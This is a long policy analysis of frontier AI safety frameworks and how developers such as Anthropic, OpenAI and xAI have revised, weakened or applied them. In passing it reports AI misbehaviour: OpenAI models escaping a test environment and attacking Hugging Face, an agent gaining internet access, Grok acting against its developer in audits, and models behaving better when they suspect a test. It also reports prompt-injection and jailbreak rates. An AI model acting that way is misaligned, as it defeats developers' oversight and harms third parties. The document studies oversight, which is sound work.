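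A protection that passes its test can also stop covering everything later. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, as ai.rud.is notes. It then raised its past assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low". Anthropic has more experience with these classifiers than almost any adopter, so an adopter should probably expect gaps of its own and assign someone to look for them.

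### Protecting the weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which defines five levels by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
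| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The sums are what an attacker might spend rather than the cost of defence, but they still show how quickly the problem grows, with the attacker's budget rising a thousandfold between the second level and the fourth. A well-run software company might reach the second level with ordinary good practice. At the third level, it must also guard against its own employees, which usually means that fewer researchers have access to the weights and everyone works more slowly.

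In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's second security level for models that could help substantially with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A company can easily copy one of these levels into its own framework, but outsiders would struggle to check whether the company had reached it.

### Deciding on a release

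After testing a model, a company must decide whether to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The group has no veto, since OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. The executives who make those decisions are also responsible for the company's revenue, so the process depends heavily on the board's willingness to overrule them.

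The framework did restrict OpenAI's work before Astra's release. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed new precautions to early evidence about Astra and to an incident in July, in which OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company as rewriting its whole safety rulebook.

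It is hard to tell how much of this came from the framework and how much from embarrassment at having attacked another company. But a company without evaluators would not have had the evidence about Astra.

### OpenAI's September pause and its new arrangements

OpenAI paused work again soon after Astra's release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, an AI agent in training gained limited internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the job after two and a half hours, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

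That day was a Sunday, so OpenAI evidently had people on call at the weekend who could read an alert about an agent's behaviour. It was also able to leave its most important training idle for eleven days, at a cost it has not disclosed. A start-up that rents computers by the month and has promised investors a model by the autumn would find such a pause much harder.

OpenAI set out its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models in research and by staff. Staff can halt a research job's output centrally within 35 seconds.

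Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident to the public, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. For its most capable models, OpenAI also has outsiders run tests before release, and in November it began hosting outside assessors inside the company. The scheme needs reviewers at three points, continuous monitoring and an incident team. OpenAI does not say how many people do this work.

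OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documents before anyone continued a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies have to make. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and admitted that AI companies cannot yet match the rigour of those industries.

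### Monitoring and looking back

After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and people to look for customers who misuse it, including those who spread their activity over several accounts. A company also has to search its own records when it learns of a problem, which can involve a lot of material. In its investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it discovered that this search had missed some transcripts, and it found the fourth incident in those.

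Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work. Automation makes the review possible, but Anthropic then depends on Claude to judge the behavior of models like itself accurately. The wider search did find the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident partly because it had to prepare records for an outsider, which is an argument for outside review even at a company with plenty of staff.

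### The retreat from pause pledges

Anthropic can do all this work, but it dropped its pledge to pause, the most demanding promise in its framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the system of required safeguards for each capability level. The company now separates the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry from its own plans. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, some of which go to outside reviewers.

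Anthropic's main reason was competition. In the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

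The argument has some merit. If a careful company stops for a year and its rivals don't, the world may get equally dangerous models with worse safeguards, and the careful company loses money and influence. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The promise was also useful before any pause, because a company that must stop if its security is inadequate has a strong reason to pay for good security early. A Risk Report is a weaker incentive because it only gives the company a reason to explain itself.

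The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Time reported that Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Earlier versions also had a clause about competitors, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

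The other originators have similar clauses. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check, since outsiders can see whether the company has made an announcement.

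According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in summer 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The reviewers share many of the institute's concerns about AI, so they were likely to be strict, but anyone can compare the old and new texts of Anthropic's policy.

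Amodei gave the fullest reply for any of these companies, answering a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", raising industry standards by showing that responsible development is possible, and argued that this works much better when the company is at the frontier. He listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as its biological safeguards, conceded that some items on Calvin's list were mistakes, and defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz, a critic who credits Anthropic for costly decisions, considers Anthropic perhaps the best of the available companies but still not good enough.

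### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic now relies on written reports instead of fixed rules, so the quality of those reports matters more. METR has reviewed several of them in 2026. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It also worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research.

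In METR's October review of the August Risk Report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment had been low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

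That is a serious criticism, because limited capability is the one protection that Anthropic is working to remove. But the review was fairly light. METR based it only on the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic drafted new versions of its February reports after METR's comments, and it gave METR much more access for a later study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but the public still has to trust METR's conclusions without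 seeing that evidence.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in places that now regulate frontier AI. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier had its own safeguards.

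In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not done this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and Astra. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the Midas Project counts at least three violations, each with a penalty of up to $1 million.

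OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, citing its investment in evaluations and safeguards and the findings it publishes in system cards. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the rules.

This reply works better for some dangers than for others. OpenAI did assess Astra's hacking ability in detail under the Preparedness Framework, so the missing tier there looks like a paperwork failure. But the Midas Project argues that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, and the allegation comes from a campaign group rather than a regulator. Still, a lack of staff seems an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI was able to investigate 11 days of stopped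 training and the tiers would fill only twelve cells of a table.

### What the adopters inherit

A company that based its framework on Anthropic's old policy now has a stricter pause promise than Anthropic does. It can keep that promise or follow Anthropic in dropping it. If it keeps the promise but has few evaluators, the promise may look better than Anthropic's and still have no effect, because without proper testing, nobody will find that the model has crossed the threshold.

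Anthropic's new policy is harder to copy than its old if-then rule, which was simple. The company now relies on long arguments about risk, and METR found weaknesses in them even though Anthropic has some of the most experienced people in the field to draw on. An adopter could easily copy the policy's flexibility without the Risk Reports and outside reviews meant to compensate for it. The text is also changing quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, and by August the company had revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An adopter needs someone to follow these changes and decide which ones make sense for its own models.

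The clauses about competitors are the worst part to copy. Anthropic's promise to delay applies if it is leading the race, so it would probably never bind a company that copied it while a year behind. Another clause lets a company relax its requirements when a rival lacks safeguards. Some rival nearly always has weaker safeguards, and if every company has the clause, each can point to another to justify relaxing.

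The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, which published its framework after the originators, among the companies that weakened their pledges. Meta may have followed the originators' example or responded to the same competition. Either way, a government or customer that wanted Meta to keep its old pledge could no longer cite Anthropic as a company that had kept its own.

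## xAI: four versions of a framework and the staff behind them

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the Grok models, is a useful adopter for separating money from internal capacity. It has plenty of money. It became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 and now trades as SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5, in July, as its first release since it went public and acquired the coding start-up Cursor. Former employees and Musk disagree about how seriously it takes safety. xAI has also published four versions of its framework in less than a year and a half, and the changes between them are informative.

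### The four texts

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* came out in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover anything xAI was selling or training at the time. Its limits were placeholders. The limit for a test of practical virology, for instance, was "X%", with 15% as an example. xAI intended to choose real limits later and planned to release an update within three months, which meant by May 2025. It missed that date and published the next version on 20 August.

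| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Example figures only | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries; dishonesty below 1 in 2 on MASK | The same two limits | No figures; "risk tiers" that xAI does not describe |
| Named benchmarks | VCT, WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench, Cybench, MASK | VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench, Cybench, MASK, a test of sycophancy | The same as in August | None |
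| Security claim | Intends to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | Has security sufficient to prevent it | The same, with encryption, access controls and monitoring | A security goal that includes insiders and state-sponsored actors; NIST 800-171 and SOC 2 |
| Governance | Plans separate risk owners for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control; anonymous reporting by staff | Risk owners, with no areas named; anonymous reporting | Risk owners who also carry out periodic audits; anonymous reporting | Risk owners; legal and compliance reviews |

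The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges. BioLP-bench and part of LAB-Bench test whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and MASK tests honesty.

xAI set both firm limits in its August *Risk Management Framework* (2025) and kept them in its December *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). The December changes were mostly legal. xAI adopted the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and declared that the framework complied with the law. In August, it had focused on events that might kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The legal definition has the same damage threshold, but its casualty threshold is more than 50 people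 killed or seriously injured.

xAI seems to have pasted parts of the December version from the August PDF. In the August version, a sentence describing BioLP-bench runs over a page break, with a footnote and the page number 4 at the break. In the December version, the footnote and number appear in the middle of the sentence, which suggests that nobody read the passage closely before publication. xAI copied only from itself here, but similar errors can prove copying between companies.

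xAI rewrote the document in June 2026. The new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) contains neither of the two limits and names no benchmark. xAI writes only that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for weapons of mass destruction, and that it uses "a set of benchmarks" for hacking and loss of control. xAI also removed a detailed list of the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok should withhold help. Specialists at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had helped xAI identify those steps.

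The June text is stronger in some places. xAI added harmful manipulation as a fourth kind of risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI also promises to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. In December it had reserved the right to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks identified by a benchmark. But the June text gives no figure and doesn't describe the tiers, so an outsider cannot tell what xAI would find unacceptable.

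xAI's security claims also became easier to check in one respect. The earlier claim about a "motivated non-state actor" sounds roughly like the third of RAND's five security levels, but xAI offered no evidence for it. The company now bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems, and SOC 2 Type II, an outside audit of whether a company's controls work over several months. Neither shows that xAI could stop a state's hackers. xAI says it will maintain a goal covering state-sponsored attackers, among others, but doesn't say it has met this goal.

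In the June text, xAI cut governance to a single paragraph. The draft had proposed a separate owner for each main risk, with one person responsible for biological weapons and another for hacking. xAI never published the owners' names or said whether they could stop a release, and the June text does not say who makes that decision either. xAI also removed the owners' periodic audits and the lines on anonymous reporting by staff and protection for whistleblowers. Staff may still have these channels, since California law protects whistleblowers whether or not a framework mentions them.

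xAI did not publish its reasons for removing the figures. The models may have outgrown the old tests, or the company may have moved its limits into a confidential document. There is also a legal reason to be vague, because under SB 53 a regulator can use every figure in the framework against the company.

### What the two limits measured

xAI and SecureBio had put together a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The draft had instead set limits on Grok's scores in tests of dangerous knowledge. A limit on answers lets a company release a model with any amount of virology knowledge, as long as training and filters keep the model from sharing it.

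Grok models score well above expert virologists on VCT. xAI's draft put the experts' average score, in their own fields, at 22.1%. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 55% for Grok 4, and SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 reports 67.4%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the draft's example limit of 15%, because xAI seems to have meant that limit for a model with its safeguards on, and it now runs the test without them. As models get better at answering virology questions, safety depends more on the filters, and a persistent attacker can ask for the same information in many different ways.

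The other limit used MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it appears to believe. Suppose a model is told to act as a car company's press officer, and a reporter asks about a recall that the company would like to deny. The testers record the model's answer, then ask about the recall separately, without the pressure, to find out what it believes. The model has lied if its first answer contradicts a belief it holds consistently.

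In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI defined the score this way:

P(lie) = questions with a consistent belief that the model contradicts ÷ all questions

The limit was P(lie) < 0.5. A question on which the model has no consistent belief can't count as a lie but still counts in the total, so a model with fewer consistent beliefs can get a better score. For example, a model with consistent beliefs on 80% of the questions could lie on nearly 62.5% of those and still pass.

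The level was undemanding in other ways too. "Less than 50%" had been the draft's example figure, and xAI adopted it in August without explaining the choice. By then xAI was already selling Grok 4, which scored 43%.

Critics say, with good reason, that MASK reveals little about loss of control. A model that lies because its instructions push it to lie is, in a sense, under control, since it is doing what its operator wants. A more worrying model would copy itself to another server, sabotage its developer's work or resist a shutdown, and it might still answer every question in MASK honestly. A model could also recognise the test and behave better than usual, a problem xAI acknowledged in its framework.

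Honesty is still relevant, because people cannot supervise a model for long if they cannot trust its reports. MASK would make sense as one measure among several, which is how xAI used it in the draft. The draft also listed four other measures, with example limits, for whether the model preferred outcomes that gave it coercive power, other kinds of power or more AIs like itself, and whether it would let people change its values. These were experimental and may not have worked well. But in August xAI dropped all four and kept MASK as its only limit for loss of control.

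One adviser may partly explain xAI's choice of tests. WMDP, VCT and MASK all have authors at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI. The early versions of xAI's framework were more specific than those of most late adopters, which counts against the expectation that late frameworks will be vague. But a company can get specific tests from an adviser without having a team that runs and interprets them.

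### Wording from the EU code

xAI's June text draws heavily on the EU Code of Practice, whose safety chapter the company has signed. Measure 3.1 of the code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) lists eight suggested ways for a company to gather information about a risk before it tests its own model. xAI lists the same eight in the same order.

| Code of Practice, Measure 3.1 | xAI, June 2026 |
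|---|---|
| web searches | web searches |
| literature reviews | literature reviews |
| market analyses | market analysis |
| reviews of training data | reviews of training data |
| historical incident data and incident databases | historical incident data and incident databases |
| forecasting of general trends | forecasting of general trends |
| expert interviews and/or panels | expert interviews and/or panels |
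| lay interviews, surveys, community consultations | lay interviews, surveys, community consultations |

Both lists end with the same phrase about research on how models affect people, "including vulnerable groups". xAI left out most of the Code's explanations, such as the suggestion to check training data for signs of tampering. It cites the Code in two footnotes.

The next paragraph of xAI's text follows Measure 3.2 just as closely, listing the Code's evaluation methods in the same order. One of them is "human uplift studies", such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. xAI wrote only that its evaluations "may include" such studies, and the Grok 4.6 card has no results from one.

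xAI did make changes, and these are more revealing than the copied parts. In Measure 4.2, companies promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, and xAI repeated this almost word for word. Samwald and colleagues then list what a company "will" do if the risks are not acceptable. First, it will keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. xAI changed "will" to "may" and replaced this item with tiered access, in which some features go only to trusted customers. It kept the last item, another round of risk assessment, nearly unchanged. Someone at xAI evidently read this passage with care and removed the explicit commitment to hold a model back.

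xAI also omitted most of the Code's eleven examples of how to monitor a model after release. It kept four, including user feedback and watching public forums, but left out rewards for people who find flaws and support for outside researchers. Under the Code, a company carries out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year, with smaller evaluations at other times, although it does say it will run evaluations before any wide release.

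The biggest gap in xAI's framework is the missing risk tiers. The Code requires companies to describe and justify measurable tiers in their frameworks, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but does not publish any, so the public document repeats the wording of a procedure without the part that would constrain the company. The Code also requires companies to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework, so regulators may have a fuller version that includes the tiers.

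### Releases and system cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Marks worked for a competitor, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish such reports, and Musk had warned for years that AI was dangerous.

The release broke with the practice of other companies, but it probably did not break xAI's own framework. The draft covered only models that were not yet in development in February 2025, and xAI later disclosed that it began training Grok 4 around September 2024. The draft also listed benchmark results among the things xAI "may publish". The missed May deadline still mattered, because finishing the framework on time would have put real limits in place two months before xAI released Grok 4.

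xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, the same day as the new framework. The company has published several more since. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, it described tests before deployment that were "largely similar" to those for Grok 4.

The Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, reports that the model complied with 30% of the plainly malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test that includes fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The testers made no attempt to trick it in these tasks. Hidden instructions in the material it was reading misled it in 33% of attempts. When the testers added a system prompt that encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4.

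For the same card, xAI ran an automated audit of how the model behaves in invented situations, using a tool it built on Petri 2.0, which Anthropic researchers helped to write. xAI found that Grok 4.20 worked against the company in 4% of the relevant scenarios, down from 12% for Grok 4. In about 9% of audit scenarios, the model said it might be in a test. The audit is much more relevant to loss of control than MASK is, yet the framework set no limit on its results. xAI did more here than it had promised, so it must have had someone who knew how to run such an audit.

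The card was weaker on what xAI had promised. The December framework was in force, and its only biological limit was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. xAI wrote that its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but did not give the rate. The model did meet the limit on dishonesty, with a score of 27%. On hacking, xAI reasoned that Grok 4.20 does not substantially increase the risk because it "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities", a standard that any model meets if a competitor's is at least as dangerous.

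Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, a week after the new framework took effect. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for it, dated 14 July, called the model's dangerous knowledge "sub-threshold" but gave no threshold. In August, the company wrote that Grok 4.6's scores on dual-use knowledge were also "below the FAIF safety thresholds". FAIF is its abbreviation for the June framework, which contains no thresholds. The company may have set thresholds internally, but it asks readers to accept that a model that scores three times as high as expert virologists on VCT is below an unpublished limit. The Midas Project made a similar complaint about OpenAI's unpublished risk tiers.

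SpaceXAI also switched its honesty test to MASK-Rectified, a version that does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on this version and Grok 4.6 scored 1.90%. The change is reasonable, because the press officer in the earlier example may only be acting, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the fall from 27% comes from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading.

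The refusal results suggest that xAI's reason for dropping the biological limit was not that its models were failing to meet it. On the company's internal tests, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biological queries and 96.7% of chemical ones, and Grok 4.6 refused every query of both kinds. The test questions differ from SecureBio's, but the models failed to refuse well under 1 in 20.

The August card also shows signs of competent work. In July, xAI had listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known security flaws, and noted that the model had refused the tasks. In August it used Anthropic's result without safeguards, 78.1%, which readers need to compare abilities. xAI also tests Grok without safeguards. METR had found no passage on elicitation in xAI's framework, so on this point the company does more than its framework describes. It also gave outside evaluators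 an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 for hacking tests.

But the card does not cover everything in the framework. In June, xAI promised to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, but the card reports no test for it, although the Grok 4.20 card did. It also omits the audit for sabotage, and for loss of control it reports only on honesty and sycophancy. xAI may have run other tests without publishing them. Five days after publication, the company corrected the results of four evaluations, including MASK and self-harm. That is better than leaving the errors, but it suggests that the first version was hurried.

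More than half of the card's 41 pages are about how useful the model is. SpaceXAI thanks 14 evaluation partners by name, but only one of them, Scale AI, ran a safety test that appears in the card. SpaceXAI also presents the automation of AI research as a selling point. It reports that an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours speeding up the software that runs it, tried 297 changes, and produced three that are now in use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat such automation as a danger that needs a threshold. Until December, xAI's framework at least listed a measure of it among the things the company might publish, but the June text does not mention it.

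SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes a new, larger base model with "an entirely new safeguard stack". It reports that the model let through 3.3% of risky dual-use prompts on the company's hacking test. The previous figure was 6.9%, but the test had changed, so the two are hard to compare. The announcement doesn't link to a model card, which looks like a step back after a year in which the company had become more regular about publishing them.

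### The sexualised images

Around the turn of 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, got Grok to alter photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which appeared publicly on the site. This is the incident for which Grok is best known, and it had little to do with any of these thresholds. In January, *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised its weak age checks and failing content moderation. US states sued over the images later in 2026.

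Most of this falls outside the framework. The text xAI had published on 30 December covered malicious use and loss of control, and its limits concerned biological and chemical weapons, and honesty. Sexualised images do not meet a threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so a court could find that xAI broke the law on every one of them without finding that it crossed a threshold.

One part of the framework, a "basic refusal policy", would cover many requests for sexual images of children. Under this policy, xAI said, its models decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm to others. The June text is a little broader, since xAI mentions harm to fundamental rights, but its four main risks still don't include sexual abuse.

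The system cards are no better as a check on this. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 complied with none of the requests in its child safety test. But Grok 4.6 produces only text. Images come from a separate product, Grok Imagine, which could fail seriously even if the language model scores perfectly.

The scandal is more relevant to xAI's internal capacity than to the framework's limits. In December, xAI had presented Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because the company "monitors public interaction with Grok" and could respond rapidly to risks. The scandal tested that claim unusually clearly within days, because the harmful pictures were on its sister company's site, where anyone could see them. If xAI was slow to act there, it would probably do worse with a quiet attempt to get help with a pathogen, though different people may handle the two problems. The failure could also have come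 from a decision to permit more sexual content, in which case more staff would not have prevented it.

### The dispute over staff

Many people left xAI in February 2026, including the co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba. The reasons are unclear. Musk described a reorganisation, while former employees told The Verge that the company neglected safety, and one said its safety organisation was dead. They had inside knowledge, but The Verge did not name them, and people who leave in a reorganisation may have grievances. Devin Kim's lawsuit against the company also gives only one side's account, which a court has yet to test.

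Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI and did not need a separate department. His view has some merit, because a safety department without power can be the kind of structure that Meyer and Rowan described. Making safety part of every engineer's job can also work where failures quickly become obvious, as with a faulty valve on a rocket. But an engineer who trains Grok may never learn that it helped someone work on a pathogen, and looking for such cases takes time away from the next release.

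The reply also fits badly with the framework in force at the time, in which xAI had promised risk owners who would be responsible for particular risks and would audit whether the company followed its own rules. Making everyone responsible for a risk does not give it an owner in that sense. Musk could have answered the former employees by naming the owners or publishing an audit.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the company publishes very little about its staff, so such a team could exist without public evidence of it. The system cards show that some people there can build refusal tests, run an alignment audit and measure a model without its safeguards. They don't show how many such people there are, whether the people who wrote the April card still work there, or whether any of them could delay a launch. The sabotage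 audit disappeared between April and August, possibly because xAI lost a few skilled people or because it decided to publish less.

xAI has made some improvements since February. Besides the security standards and the new safeguards for Grok 4.7, it has invited selected cybersecurity partners to use that model's attacking abilities for defensive research. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, success with its standard set of jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's refusals, fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. On another set, StrongREJECT, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Nearly all of these figures come from the company's own tests, and most concern refusals, which also protect its reputation with business customers. They are better evidence of engineers working on filters than of anyone with the authority to hold back a release.

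EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that by 10 November the company was training its next model with reinforcement learning. Musk attributed part of the delay to the company replacing much of its training software with its own systems. A company that can do that certainly has the resources to run a manipulation test and publish a model card on the day of release.

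## Magic, Naver and Cohere: frameworks at small developers

xAI could afford much more safety work than it has published. Magic, Naver and Cohere had less to work with when they published their frameworks between July 2024 and February 2025. Magic, a San Francisco start-up that trains coding models, had about two dozen employees in August 2024. Cohere had several hundred in 2025. Naver is a large company, with South Korea's leading search engine and more than 10 trillion won (about $7 billion) in revenue in 2024, but it is a minor developer of frontier models.

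None of the three developers was ready to do the kind of testing that OpenAI did on Astra, and each promised less in a different way. Magic postponed the work until its models reached a certain test score. Naver set a schedule for a class of models that may never have included its own. Cohere left most catastrophic risks out of its framework.

### Magic's coding trigger

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy, from July 2024, covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and models that can copy themselves and adapt. It contains no finished tests for any of these. Magic promised to develop the tests later and to watch its models' scores on LiveCodeBench in the meantime. On this benchmark, a model writes programs to solve problems from programming contests, and each program has to pass hidden checks.

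If a model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, Magic's engineers must tell the company's leadership and board, and Magic must run its dangerous-capability evaluations. If it has not developed adequate evaluations by then, it must halt model development until they are ready. Magic also has private coding tests, with unpublished thresholds, that can trigger the same steps.

Magic's 50% threshold made sense in July 2024. The best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 48.8% on recent questions, so a Magic model above 50% might have been the best coding model in the world. But public models passed the threshold within months. On the *LiveCodeBench* ranking by Vals AI, a company that tests models, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 scores 50.3%, and DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download from January 2025, scores 70.2%. By September 2026, when the ranking was last updated, 117 of its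 143 entries were above 50% and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores are so high.

Even very small projects now start with models that score above Magic's threshold. Nous Research built *NousCoder-14B* by training a small open model on 48 chips for four days, which raised its LiveCodeBench score from 60.8% to 67.9%. LiveCodeBench's questions change between editions, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

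If Magic had kept pace with the best public models, it would have had about five months, from July to December 2024, to build evaluations for four dangers. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took three months of laboratory work, after planning and recruitment, and covered only part of one danger. Magic would also have needed realistic hacking targets, research tasks long enough to be informative, and people who could get the model's best performance on all of them. Five evaluators would have been about a fifth of its staff. A company in that position would more likely have run a few public benchmarks, which are better than nothing but fall far short of the evaluations Magic had promised.

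### What Magic has reported

Magic has since become a more serious developer. In an update from 8 September, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic says it is probably the smallest team in the world training models with a trillion parameters. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a catalogue of software vendors, lists it with between 51 and 200 employees. The update has extensive data on training efficiency but no LiveCodeBench score and no results for any of the four dangers. Magic does not seem to have published such results elsewhere.

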